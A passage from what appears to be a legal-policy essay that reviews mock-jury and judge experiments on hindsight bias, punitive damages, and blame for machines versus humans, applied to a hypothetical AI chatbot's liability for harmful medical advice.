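Among the citizens, 33% decided against the railroad in foresight and 67% in hindsight. Among judges, 15% did so in foresight and 25% in hindsight. The difference among judges was not statistically significant, although Hastie and Viscusi expected that it would have been in a larger sample.

The researchers had also asked half the citizens to decide as jurors and the other half to give their personal opinion. Lempert obtained each group's results from Hastie and reported them in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards* (1999). The table shows them alongside the results for the flood.

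| Participants | Against the defendant, before → after | Average estimate of the risk, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Students, flood | 24% → 57% | 9% → 13% |
| Citizens deciding as jurors, railroad | 37% → 59% | 37% → 56% |
| Citizens giving their own opinion, railroad | 29% → 75% | 32% → 63% |
| Judges, railroad | 15% → 25% | 20% → 36% |

The estimated risk rose in every row of the table but never quite doubled. In the chatbot example, jurors had to exaggerate the risk at least fourfold before thorough care would fail Hand's test. If the effect were the size shown in the table, jurors who applied the formula would therefore still find the careful developer not negligent. The experiments don't settle how far people exaggerate rare risks, because a 37% risk can't quadruple as a 0.5% risk can.

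Jurors may not reason by Hand's formula. Some of the hindsight group learned that the accident had caused $24 million in damage, and others that it had caused $240,000. The repairs would have cost almost ten times the smaller amount, so under Hand's test the railroad was not negligent, let alone reckless, even if a derailment had been certain. Yet 66% of the participants given the smaller figure decided against the railroad, compared with 68% of those given the larger one. Lempert replied that they may have been thinking of the damage such an accident could have caused, which the researchers never asked them to estimate. He also noted that the judges never saw the $240,000 version.

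### The dispute over judges and jurors

Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges, not juries, should decide liability for punitive damages, or that states should consider abolishing such damages. Exxon had paid for part of the research while fighting a punitive award of about $5 billion over the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Lempert praised Hastie's integrity and did not dismiss the work because of its funding, but he thought the experiment could not support the conclusion, mainly because of its scripts.

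The two groups of citizens had received different facts. The foresight group was told that most derailments do little damage, that a train of about a hundred cars often has a single tank car of detergent, and that a spill could disrupt a trout hatchery. The hindsight script left out the reassurance about typical derailments and described the hatchery as "devastated". Only the hindsight group learned that the railroad had already been found negligent. The tasks also differed, and a person might oppose a government order to stop the trains but still want to punish the railroad after a spill. Lempert argued that these differences could have produced the gap without any hindsight bias, though he thought it likely that jurors do have the bias.

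He also objected to the comparison with judges. The judges had signed up for a course in law and economics, which may attract people friendlier to business, and they were already less inclined to side against the railroad before any accident. Relative to each group's starting point, verdicts against the railroad rose by 67% among judges and 59% among citizens deciding as jurors. Estimates of the risk rose by 16 percentage points among judges and 19 among jurors.

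Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, replied that judges and jurors had gone through the same procedure, so any fault in the wording affected both. They firmly rejected Lempert's specific criticisms of the method but did not rebut them in detail. They also repeated that the hindsight group had the same information as the foresight group apart from the accident, which is hard to reconcile with the passages Lempert quoted from the scripts.

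Their reply helps with the comparison between judges and jurors, but not with the size of the bias in either group. Even the comparison is weaker than it looks. Among only the citizens who decided as jurors, verdicts against the railroad rose by 22 points, compared with 10 among judges. With so few people in each group, chance could easily produce a 12-point gap.

Other experiments have found hindsight bias in judges too. In *Inside the Judicial Mind*, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five errors of judgment, including hindsight bias, and found a significant effect for each. The hindsight question concerned a prisoner's appeal against a court sanction. All the judges read the same facts, but different groups were told of different outcomes, and each judge was then asked which outcome had been most likely. Upholding the sanction was the choice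 of 82% of the judges told that the appeals court had upheld it, but of only 28% of those told that the court had thrown it out.

That question was about predicting a court's decision, not about a precaution. A 2016 experiment by Oeberst and Goeckenjan is a closer match. It found that hindsight biased judges' assessments of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. But judges can sometimes resist this bias. *Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes an experiment in which 24% of judges would have issued a warrant to search a car, and 28% approved the same search after learning that the police had found drugs and a murder weapon, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guthrie and his colleagues suspected that the detailed law on searches had made the judges think more carefully. Negligence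 law gives jurors much less detail to work through.

### When the accident is real evidence

Some of the difference between judgments made in foresight and in hindsight may reflect sound reasoning. Suppose an observer thinks that the chance of a flood each winter is either 2% or 20%, and considers both equally likely, so her estimate is 11%. If the river floods in the first winter, the higher figure becomes ten times as likely as the lower one, and her estimate should rise to about 18%. *Hindsight Evidence*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, argues that courts have failed to treat outcomes systematically as evidence of the risk.

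But a negligence verdict should use 11% if that was the best estimate the city could have made beforehand. The 18% estimate may still be the right one for deciding what the city should do next winter. Lempert relied on this distinction when he argued that hindsight can help punitive damages set a better price on future risks while making them less fair as punishment for past conduct.

The distinction matters less when there is a long record. Lempert's example is a vaccine that has caused about 400 serious reactions in 20 million doses, or one per 50,000. One more reaction gives jurors almost no new information. He suspected that such a record might also protect jurors from bias.

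Later experiments give his suspicion some support. Kneer and Skoczeń (2022), in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, ran ten preregistered experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the first, a strawberry farmer decides to spend money on her workers' kitchens instead of flood protection. Participants who read that a flood then killed three people rated the prior risk, her negligence and her blame higher than participants who read that the river stayed low. The effect was much smaller when the same people considered both endings, which suggests that participants would themselves consider most of it a mistake. Having an expert state the prior probability reduced the effect more than the other remedies tested.

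The basic hindsight effect has replicated in a test close to a negligence judgment, with a far larger sample than in 1995, but its size in a real courtroom is much less certain. The systematic review *Hindsight bias and law* also covers medical malpractice, patents and criminal cases.

### What the experiments leave out

None of the mock jurors in the flood or railroad studies deliberated. Lempert thought discussion might correct some errors, especially if a judge had warned jurors about them. Hastie and Viscusi cited research on groups to argue that discussion is unlikely to correct a strong bias that the members share. That research gives reason to doubt that deliberation would correct the bias, but it can't show what twelve people would do after weeks of evidence.

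The railroad participants watched a 15-minute video with a script of fewer than 3,000 words. At a real trial, the defense would call experts to explain what the company knew and why its choices made sense at the time. The flood study had opposing witnesses, but it left out the burden of proof, which should favor the defendant in a close case.

Real jurors also know that somebody will have to pay. Hindsight shifted the verdicts of citizens who only imagined themselves as jurors by 22 points, compared with 46 points for those who gave a personal opinion. Lempert thought the effect might be smaller still among actual jurors. Rachlinski (2000), in *Heuristics and Biases in the Courts*, adds that courts have adapted to the bias in many ways that experiments usually leave out.

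Because most cases settle, lawyers, clients and mediators make most of the judgments that matter. Like jurors, they know the accident happened, and Kamin and Rachlinski expected them to share the hindsight bias. They would also often judge a case without the courtroom procedures that might restrain that bias.

### A failure that nobody had catalogued

Suppose a developer has tested its chatbot against every known type of dangerous medical answer. A user then mixes two languages in one question, and the chatbot recommends ten times the safe dose. The injury costs $3 million, and engineers can find the flaw afterwards with a $2,000 test. To a jury comparing those figures, the test looks like something the developer obviously should have run.

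After an accident that caused $3 million of harm, jurors may learn that a $2,000 test would have prevented it. But before the accident, that test might have been one of 5,000 that seemed equally worthwhile. If only one of them would have exposed a serious flaw, running them all would have cost $10 million to prevent $3 million of harm. Hindsight can therefore mislead jurors about which precaution was worth taking, as well as about how likely the accident was.

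In both the drawbridge and railroad studies, somebody had identified the danger in advance. A city commission had written a memo about flooding, and a federal agency had ordered the trains to stop. The studies are therefore closer to the case of the developer whose own report showed a 4% error rate, and they do not test how jurors judge a failure that nobody had identified. Hindsight bias might be larger in that situation, because the jury has no record to anchor its estimate, or smaller, because the defense can truthfully say that nobody had thought of the failure.

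Hindsight would probably weaken the incentive to take thorough care, but in the earlier example the firm still has one. There, thorough care costs $0.3 million more than light care and halves the 1% chance of a $100 million accident. Suppose jurors would hold the firm liable for an accident 90% of the time after light care. The flood percentages can serve purely as an illustration for thorough care, with liability 24% of the time without hindsight and 57% with it. After its extra cost, thorough care then saves the firm $480,000 without hindsight and $315,000 with it. Even with hindsight, the firm gains by making an accident less likely, as it did with the jury that always finds fault.

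Kamin and Rachlinski predicted that potential defendants would respond to hindsight bias by spending too much on precautions. *How to Design Auditor Liability When Judges Suffer from Hindsight Bias* (Bigus and Georgiou, 2025) reaches a similar result with a model in which auditors anticipate the bias and are likely to work harder than they should. This response seems plausible where extra work can satisfy the court, but less so for failures no one had catalogued, because a plaintiff can always point to the one test the developer did not run. A developer that expects to lose in court however much it tests may stop adding tests and restrict the product instead.

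This assumes that developers anticipate the bias. According to Hastie and Viscusi, Rachlinski believes that defendants usually do. Hastie and Viscusi think verdicts are too erratic for companies to predict and will lead to poor decisions about which risks to take.

If jurors ignored hindsight completely and considered only what a company knew, Lempert argued, companies might avoid gathering information about their risks, since it is hard to blame a company for an accident it didn't know could happen. In principle a jury could fault a developer for not looking, but that is difficult to prove. Some hindsight might therefore push a developer to search for unknown failures before its users find them. It could also discourage the search if jurors treated each discovery as proof of recklessness. These experiments did not vary how hard the defendant had looked for risks.

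## Experiments on punitive damages and on companies that weigh lives against costs

Punitive damages are the biggest threat to a developer that knew about a danger. Jurors decide whether its conduct was bad enough to punish, then turn their disapproval into a sum of money. In the late 1990s, a group of psychologists, economists and lawyers ran experiments on both decisions. They also tested whether jurors punish a company for comparing the cost of a safety measure with the lives it would save.

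### Agreement on outrage but not on dollars

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) separated people's moral judgments from the amounts they would award. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) described the same study for lawyers. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of Travis County, Texas, and paid them $35 each. Every participant read ten short cases in which an injured customer sued a company. There were 28 versions in all, because the company was either medium-sized or large and the severity of the injury also varied in four of the cases. Participants were asked to assume that the plaintiff had already won $200,000 in compensation.

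One group rated how outrageous the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely to punish it, both on a scale from 0 to 6. The remaining participants wrote down a dollar amount for punitive damages.

Different kinds of people ranked the cases in almost the same order. Across the 28 versions, the average punishment ratings of men and women had a correlation of 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Black, white and Hispanic participants agreed about as closely, and so did rich and poor participants. Women were a little harsher than men, by about a third of a point.

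The researchers then estimated how well one jury's decision would predict another's. For each case they drew twelve participants at random, took the median answer as the verdict, and repeated this many times. Verdicts from separate sets of simulated juries correlated at 0.89 for punishment ratings and 0.87 for outrage ratings, but only 0.42 for dollar awards. With juries of thirty, the correlation for dollar awards would have been 0.80.

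The table shows six of the cases, all against a large company. The last column gives the range that contained 95% of the simulated awards.

| Plaintiff | Average punishment rating (0–6) | Median award | Range of awards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joan (more serious injury) | 5.14 | $2 million | $500,000 to $15 million |
| Mary | 4.79 | $1 million | $290,000 to $4 million |
| Susan | 3.27 | $300,000 | $100,000 to $1 million |
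| Carl | 2.64 | $200,000 | $50,000 to $750,000 |
| Jack (more serious injury) | 1.24 | $0 | $0 to $350,000 |
| Sarah | 0.51 | $0 | $0 to $1,000 |

Sunstein and colleagues attributed the result to the difference between the two kinds of scale. A scale from 0 to 6 is bounded, and each end is labeled in words so that people know what the numbers mean. A dollar scale starts at zero and has no upper end. When psychologists ask people to judge the brightness of lights on an unbounded scale, they usually begin with a reference light, called a modulus, and tell everyone what number to give it, but jurors setting punitive damages have no such reference.

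Suppose two jurors both rate the developer in Reyes's case 5 out of 6 for punishment. One bases the award on a multiple of her $1.6 million in compensation and writes $5 million. The other bases it on a week of the company's revenue and writes $200 million. Their awards differ by a factor of 40 even though they agree about the conduct. Twelve people's punishment ratings predicted the whole sample's typical awards better than the dollar amounts written down by twelve other people did, with a correlation of 0.77 compared with 0.69.

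Company size affected the damages awarded much more than the punishment ratings. When Joan sued a medium-sized company instead of a large one, the average rating was almost the same (5.03), but the median award fell from $2 million to $900,000. A large AI developer should therefore expect to pay more than a start-up for the same conduct, even if jurors think no worse of the larger company.

Even erratic awards give companies an incentive to behave well. The lowest award in Joan's range is higher than the highest in Jack's, so a company that moves from outrageous conduct to a minor lapse can expect to pay much less. But the ranges for Susan and Carl mostly overlap, so a company that improves modestly can't count on any one jury to award less. Sunstein and colleagues accepted that unpredictable awards need not distort the decisions of a company that considers only the average award, as firms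 in the economic models do. They expected real managers to be more cautious because of the risk of an extremely large award.

### Deliberation made awards larger

The simulated jurors never spoke to each other. The researchers used the median of their answers because earlier studies of groups suggested that it predicts the result of discussion fairly well. They tested this in a second study, *Deliberating about Dollars* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 2000), with more than 500 mock juries drawn from over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens. Each person judged the case alone before the group discussed it and agreed on a verdict.

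Discussion raised dollar awards. The juries' awards were systematically higher than the median of their members' earlier judgments, and in 27% of the juries the award was at least as high as the highest amount any member had favored beforehand. Sunstein and colleagues attributed this to a "rhetorical asymmetry", meaning that arguments for a higher award persuade people more easily than arguments for a lower one. For example, a juror can easily argue that $5 million is a trivial sum for a technology company, which leaves a juror who wants $1 million to explain why the company deserves a lighter penalty.

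When juries rated punishment on a bounded scale instead, deliberation raised high ratings and lowered low ones. A developer whose conduct jurors find only slightly blameworthy may therefore benefit from deliberation, at least in its punishment rating. Deliberation also made dollar awards more erratic, so the ranges in the table probably understate the spread among real juries.

However, discussion may not make every error worse. The psychologist Robert MacCoun pointed to evidence that groups are somewhat less prone to hindsight bias than individuals (MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*).

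In two real Alabama suits over repainted BMWs, one jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages and the other awarded none. The cases were identical and came before the same judge, according to the publisher's description of *Punitive Damages: How Juries Decide* (2002), a book that collects these experiments. A single pair of cases can't show how often juries differ this much.

### Punishing the company that did the sums

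The economist W. Kip Viscusi, who also worked on the railroad study, tested how jurors respond to a company's written risk analysis, which is closer to a developer's worry about its own files. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), he gave almost 500 jury-eligible citizens a case about a car accident. In some versions the company had analyzed the risk in writing before deciding against a safety improvement, and in others it had made the same decision without a written analysis. The analyses also differed in quality and in the value they placed on a life.

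Regulators in the United States do such analyses routinely. They use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of dying. If workers demand an extra $910 a year to take a job with a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death, 10,000 of them together receive $9.1 million for one expected death. *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (Viscusi, 2015) reports that the Department of Transportation was using this figure in 2015. Leaving aside injuries and property damage, a safety rule passes the test if it costs less than $9.1 million per death prevented.

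A company that made the same comparison and found the improvement too expensive should in theory have a good defense, because it would not even be negligent under Judge Hand's test. But the mock jurors awarded punitive damages more often when the company had analyzed the risk, and even a sound analysis did not protect it. When the company followed the regulators' method and used a higher value of life, the awards went up. Viscusi concluded that jurors had used the company's figure as an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates toward it.

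He suggested that jurors wrongly compare one person's death with the few dollars per car that a part would have cost, whereas the company had to compare the cost of fitting the part to every car with the number of deaths it could expect to prevent. He regarded this as a form of hindsight bias.

MacCoun accepted Viscusi's result but doubted that hindsight explained it. Viscusi had no evidence that the jurors who read an analysis thought the accident more likely than the others did. Everyone in the experiment knew about the accident, so knowledge of the outcome could not explain the difference between the groups. MacCoun suggested that jurors may reject trading lives against money. If so, a warning about hindsight would not help, and it is less obvious that the jurors made an error. A person might reasonably think that a company should not decide on its own, for its own profit, which deaths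 are too expensive to prevent.

This disagreement matters to developers because a good expert witness might correct jurors who misunderstand probabilities, but if jurors object to the comparison itself, the expert would be explaining in more detail what offends them. Viscusi's later paper, *How Jurors Fail to Promote Efficiency* (2002), partly supports both views. Mock jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the awards varied with how the company's economic analysis was presented at trial. In a second experiment, jurors were unable or unwilling to follow model instructions that would have led them to economically efficient awards.

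### A developer with an estimate in its files

Suppose a developer estimates that its chatbot will give fatally wrong advice in one of every 20 million conversations about health. With 400 million such conversations a year, it expects 20 deaths. A second model that checks every answer would prevent ten of them, at a cost of $150 million a year, or $15 million per life saved. Valuing each life at $9.1 million, the developer puts the benefit at only $91 million. It records this analysis and releases the chatbot without the second model.

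A regulator using the same figures could have reached the same decision. But a jury would hear about one user who died and learn that the check cost about 38 cents per conversation. It would also see a document in which the company predicted 20 deaths and decided to accept ten that it could have prevented. The plaintiff's lawyer would need little other evidence to argue malice under the California instruction.

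A competitor might release an equally dangerous chatbot without making any estimates. Its users would be no safer, but Viscusi's results suggest that jurors would be less likely to award punitive damages against the competitor. A developer may therefore avoid written estimates for the same reason that the firm in the earlier example skipped its $20,000 test. The problem may be greater for rare catastrophes. *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi's companion paper on the same sample, reported that people applied negligence rules worst when the probability was low and the possible loss large, and that state judges made fewer errors.

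Yet the company declined the improvement in every version of the experiment, which left out the possibility that a careful analysis may change a company's decision. A developer that uses a higher value of life will adopt more safety measures, and so will have fewer injury claims to defend. If the second model in the example cost $80 million instead of $150 million, the analysis would justify it. The penalty applies only to measures that the developer considers and rejects, but there will always be some, because no developer adopts every measure it can think of.

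### The Pinto and the Malibu

The best-known real case about such an analysis is Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co. In 1972, a Ford Pinto that had stopped on a freeway caught fire when another car hit it from behind. The driver died, and her thirteen-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was seriously injured. The plaintiffs blamed the fuel filler pipe and the position of the tank behind the rear axle. The jury awarded $3.1 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages, but the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million.

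Ford became notorious for a memo on fuel tank fires in which its analysts compared the cost of a design change, $137.5 million at $11 per vehicle, with benefits of $49.6 million. They counted each burn death as a loss of $200,000. In the popular version of the story, Ford calculated that paying Pinto victims would be cheaper than fixing the car.

The law professor Gary Schwartz checked this story in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991) and found most of it wrong. The memo was about fires after rollovers, not rear-end collisions. Ford wrote it for federal regulators who were planning a safety rule, and it covered American vehicles in general. The memo's figures fit his account, since $137.5 million at $11 per vehicle pays for 12.5 million vehicles, far too many to be Pintos. According to WardsAuto's summary of his research, the memo did not discuss tort liability. But Viscusi, who cites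 Schwartz, says the plaintiffs still used it in court to show Ford's disregard for life.

Sources also disagree somewhat about where the $200,000 came from. Viscusi traces it to the compensation courts usually award for a death, while WardsAuto attributes Ford's use of a value of life to the regulators, who used one themselves. Either way, the figure was too low. Compensation mostly replaces the family's lost income and leaves out what the person who died would have paid to stay alive.

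The low value placed on each death decided the result. Ford expected the change to prevent 180 burn deaths, and it would have paid for itself if each death had been valued at about $690,000. The Department of Transportation's $9.1 million is worth roughly $1.7 million in 1973 money. People were poorer then and may have been willing to pay less for safety, but that value would have to fall by about 60% to justify leaving the vehicles as they were. A better analysis would probably have supported making the change.

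In 1973 a General Motors engineer, Edward Ivey, wrote a similar document. He also valued each death at $200,000 and calculated that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He added that "it is really impossible to put a value on human life". After a Georgia jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages over a fatal fire in a GM pickup, jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew", referring to GM.

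The largest award came in Anderson v. General Motors. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered GM to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages to people badly burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. Viscusi attributes the award partly to GM's explicit analysis of fire risks and the cost of design changes. The trial judge later reduced the punitive damages to about $1.1 billion.

These cases are consistent with the experiment's result, but they couldn't establish it on their own. The jurors had also heard about terrible burns and about repairs that cost very little, and nobody can know what they would have awarded if the company had never done the calculation. People also tend to write about the cases with enormous verdicts. Some companies with a risk analysis did better. In Miles v. Ford Motor Co., a Texas court threw out punitive damages over a seat belt part because the part was consistent with others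 that federal regulators had found acceptable.

Viscusi believes the verdicts changed how car companies work. He noticed that GM's 315-page investigation of its faulty ignition switches, published in 2014, mentioned no safety study of the switch or any other part. He thinks GM had probably stopped writing such studies because juries had punished it for them. This is plausible, but the lack of studies could equally mean that the company didn't care much about safety, and by his own account GM staff avoided responsibility for safety in many other ways.

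### How far the experiments apply to real trials

Neil Vidmar, a psychologist who studies juries, wrote the most detailed criticism of this research. In *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004), he pointed out that Exxon had paid for much of the research and then cited it in its own litigation. Sunstein and colleagues had disclosed Exxon's support for the 899-person study and said the company bore no responsibility for their conclusions. Vidmar said he would judge the experiments on their merits, and his criticism did not depend on who had funded them.

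He thought the experiments were a poor imitation of a trial. Participants read or heard very short accounts, the information favored the plaintiff, and the defendant had no chance to argue for a smaller award. The missing defense argument seems especially important for the dollar studies. Mock jurors in related research gave larger awards when the plaintiff asked for more, so they might also respond to a number from the defense. A defense lawyer who suggested $100,000 would give jurors the reference point they lack.

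Vidmar also objected to the researchers' claim that no analysis of real verdicts contradicted them, although several studies of court records had found punitive awards to be rare and usually modest. Feigenson was milder in *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* He thought many of the findings agreed with other research but that the book presented them in a slanted way. Sunstein and colleagues saw no contradiction with the court records, because awards can follow an orderly pattern overall and still include a few that are ruinous.

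The experiments end with the verdict, but judges often reduce very large awards afterward. They cut the award in Grimshaw by 97% and the one in Anderson by more than three quarters. Mock jurors' dollar amounts are therefore a poor basis for estimating what a company would finally pay.

These objections apply less to Viscusi's finding about written analyses. A short, one-sided case can make every award too large, but it did so both for companies that had done an analysis and for those that hadn't, so the difference between them remains. In a real trial, a defense witness would also explain why the company did the analysis and which safety measures it adopted as a result. Because the size of the awards in the 2002 experiment depended on presentation, such a witness might reduce the penalty for having done an analysis. None of these studies tested whether a developer could avoid that penalty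 entirely by showing jurors the safety measures its analysis led it to adopt.

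## Are jurors hostile to corporations and to machines?

Before hearing any evidence, jurors in Reyes's case might hold it against the developer that it is a large company and that the bad advice came from a machine. The developer can't change either fact. If jurors punished it just for being rich or because a machine gave the advice, its liability would rise without giving it any new reason to take care. If jurors instead expect more care from companies and machines than from people, the developer may be able to meet that expectation.

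### Deep pockets or higher standards

*Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) cites a 1989 mock-jury experiment by Valerie Hans and David Ermann, in which participants held a corporation liable for more parts of a claim than an individual who had done the same thing. This could mean that jurors know a company has "deep pockets" and can afford to pay, which is the popular explanation for large verdicts against companies, but it could also mean that they think a company should know better.

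Comparing a corporation with a rich individual can show whether jurors respond to a defendant's wealth or to its being a corporation. In a 1996 experiment, MacCoun found that mock jurors were harder on a corporation than on a rich individual, while an individual's wealth made little difference. Hans reached a similar view from juror interviews, surveys and further experiments. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) summarizes her work as finding no support for a simple deep-pockets effect. The jurors she studied held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals, but were also more suspicious of the injured people who sued.

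A defendant's wealth probably does matter when jurors set punitive damages. In the 899-person study, large companies faced higher awards than medium-sized ones for the same conduct.

A higher standard of conduct does not always produce safer products. Jurors who demand exhaustive care from a company would affect it much as jurors with hindsight bias did in the chatbot example. The company would take exhaustive care only if doing so cost less than taking thorough care and paying the damages.

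Jurors' suspicion of plaintiffs helps the developer. Jurors who think Reyes should have read the leaflet will find for her less often, or assign her more of the fault. The developer then expects to pay less for each injury and has less reason to prevent injuries.

### The same accident with and without a driver

Most of the evidence on machines comes from studies of self-driving cars, because researchers can describe the same accident twice and change only the driver. Rachlinski and Wistrich did this with 967 trial judges, nearly all of them at judicial education conferences. In both experiments, a taxi hit a pedestrian after glare from a mirrored building fooled either the human driver or the car's sensors. The defendant was the same taxi company either way, so its wealth could not explain any difference. The judges also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

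The first experiment asked 531 judges to divide the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who had been jaywalking and glanced at her phone. On average, judges assigned the taxi 52% of the fault when it was self-driving and 43% when it had a human driver. The pedestrian would recover nothing if she bore more than half of the fault. She would have recovered something from 67% of the judges in the self-driving version and 51% in the human-driver version.

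The difference may not reflect prejudice, because a judge could reasonably hold software to a stricter standard than a human driver. A driver can cause a serious accident through a moment of inattention, whereas a software failure may stem from decisions that engineers had months to get right. The size of the effect also varied with the human driver's name in Minnesota and Texas, where judges assigned 39% of the fault to a driver named Brad and 47% to one named Bonnie. The gap between Bonnie and the machine was not statistically significant.

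The second experiment is harder to defend on these grounds. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, so the other 436 judges only had to value the pedestrian's pain and suffering. Both versions described her injuries identically, but the average award was $330,000 against the self-driving taxi and $256,000 against the human-driven one. The median was $100,000 in both. The averages differed because fewer judges awarded nothing to the victim of the self-driving taxi and, less clearly, because more awarded $1 million or more. About a fifth of the judges gave no figure, many saying they had too little information.

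Ordinary people often react the same way. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe a study by Zhang and colleagues in which participants blamed an automated system more than a human driver in five of six scenarios. In the exception, a car passed a stopped bus and hit pedestrians crossing in front of the bus. Participants may have thought only a person would guess that pedestrians might be there.

More information about an accident can remove the difference in blame between self-driving cars and human drivers. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people from several countries to judge a collision at a busy intersection. Participants first read a vague description and rated blame from 0 to 100. The self-driving car averaged 64.0 and the human taxi driver 59.8. Participants then learned whether the driver, human or machine, intended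 or wanted the crash, could have foreseen it, drove well and tried to prevent it. After that, the two received about equal blame.

Real jurors hear far more evidence than either group did, so for a developer the first rating is probably a worse guide to a trial than the second. It may be a better guide to how the public would react to a news story, or to what a plaintiff's lawyer expects at the start of a case.

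Participants blamed the company more when its self-driving car crashed, giving it an average rating of 68.4, than when its human driver did, 34.8. They gave the programmer 70.9. The victim also received more blame in the self-driving version, 26.3 compared with 20.9. Both ratings could rise because participants rated each party separately, while a jury's percentages have to add up to 100. The company's higher rating may also matter less in court than it appears to. An employer usually has to pay for its employees' negligence, so the taxi company could owe the same damages in both versions.

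Jurors may react more harshly when the machine that fails was sold as a safety device. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite experiments on betrayal by Koehler and Gershoff, in which students awarded punitive damages more often, and in larger amounts, when a defective fire alarm caused a fire than when a defective refrigerator did. A developer that advertises a medical filter might therefore face angrier jurors when the filter fails than a competitor that never offered one. That is a good reason not to exaggerate what the filter can do, but a filter that prevents many injuries is still worth including because each injury prevented is also a lawsuit avoided.

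### When a person could have stepped in

Reyes asked the chatbot the question and swallowed the tablets herself, so her case is closer to experiments in which a person and a machine share control than to the driverless taxi. In most of those experiments, participants blame the person more than the machine.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described cars with a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a human or a machine. When the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly steered into a pedestrian, participants blamed the backup, whether it was a human or a machine. In other cases both made a mistake, because the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and the backup failed to intervene. Participants then blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point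 scale in each of the first two studies.

Participants blamed the machine and its manufacturer less when a human also had a role in driving. In the second study, a single blame rating covering both the machine and its manufacturer was 75.6 when a fully automated car hit a pedestrian, 59.5 when a human was supposed to be watching, and 48.5 when the human was the main driver and the machine the backup. The human received more blame than the machine in either role, so having the last chance to prevent the accident cannot fully explain the result.

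The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports almost 5,000 respondents in total, but the gap between human and machine shrank to 2.6 points in a later study of 2,000 people. Awad and colleagues still worried that juries would be too lenient on the automated part of such cars, and suggested that federal rules might have to set the standard instead.

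A larger gap appeared when a machine handed control to a person just before a crash. In *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, Avery gave 30 jury-eligible Americans sixteen reports of such car accidents. The reports varied how often the car had let the human drive, how difficult the situation was and how long after the handoff the crash happened. Participants rated fault from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI). The average was 12.5. It was about the same when 100 meant the AI's developers, and 15.4 when 100 meant the company that created the AI. Another 35 participants gave similar answers to questions about legal liability, causation and blame.

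Many of the reports described a driver who had little chance of avoiding the crash. Decades of research have found that people lose concentration and skill when a machine does most of a task, and that they trust the machine too much. But in other reports the driver had half an hour or more at the wheel before the crash, which is a reasonable ground for blaming him. Each version had only about 30 participants, so the exact averages do not mean much.

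Avery's second experiment had a better comparison. A court adviser recommended bail of $40,000 when $5,000 would have been more usual, possibly because the defendant was Black, and the judge agreed. The judge made the same decision whether the adviser was an AI or a human expert. On a scale where 50 meant equal fault and lower numbers meant the judge was more at fault, participants put the fault at 37.6 when the adviser was an AI and 46.8 when the adviser was human.

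This result also changed when Avery told participants how handoffs set people up to fail. The average rose from 38.3 to 49.4, almost exactly equal fault. A plaintiff's expert could give jurors the same explanation at trial, but the defense would respond, which nobody did in the experiment. Jurors in a real suit also divide fault among everyone responsible. In Benavides, they assigned a third to Tesla and the rest to the driver.

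People who share a task with a machine don't always get the blame. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer found that mock jurors were less likely to hold doctors liable for decisions that agreed with an algorithm's advice. In such cases, a hospital's lawyers might blame the developer.

Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, studied how people assign blame when a human and a machine act independently and both contribute to a harm. In three studies with 628 participants, covering driving, medicine and the military, people blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and it made no difference whether that agent was a human or a machine. When people blamed one agent more, they blamed the other less.

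### Why the results point in different directions

Participants in each experiment compared the machine with a different alternative, so the findings conflict only if one expects a single answer to whether people dislike machines.

| What participants compared | Result |
|---|---|
| A self-driving taxi and a human-driven taxi in the same accident, with judges deciding | More fault for the self-driving taxi |
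| A self-driving car and a human driver in the same accident, after full details | About equal blame |
| A human and a machine who share one car and both make mistakes | More blame for the human |
| A machine and the human who has just taken over from it | Much more fault for the human |
| An independent human and machine, where one or both break a norm | More blame for whichever broke the norm |

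Rachlinski and Wistrich offer an explanation that fits most of the results in the table. People expect a machine to perform better than a person. When a machine has sole control and fails, it falls short of that expectation. When it shares control, people see the person as the weaker partner, who probably misused the machine or should have been watching it. The explanation is plausible, but none of these experiments measured such expectations well enough to confirm it.

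A Korean experiment, *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026), may help answer this question. Cho and colleagues registered their plans in December 2025 and completed the trial in March 2026 with 6,200 participants. Each participant watched animations of six nighttime accidents, divided the fault and set damages for pain and suffering. The defendant's car was either human-driven or autonomous. Some of the autonomous cars had the latest safety technology, such as an infrared camera, and some could predict and avoid accidents better than human drivers. Most participants decided the cases in legal language, and 2,000 decided them in everyday words. Some also watched a short video explaining that liability encourages companies to invest in safety.

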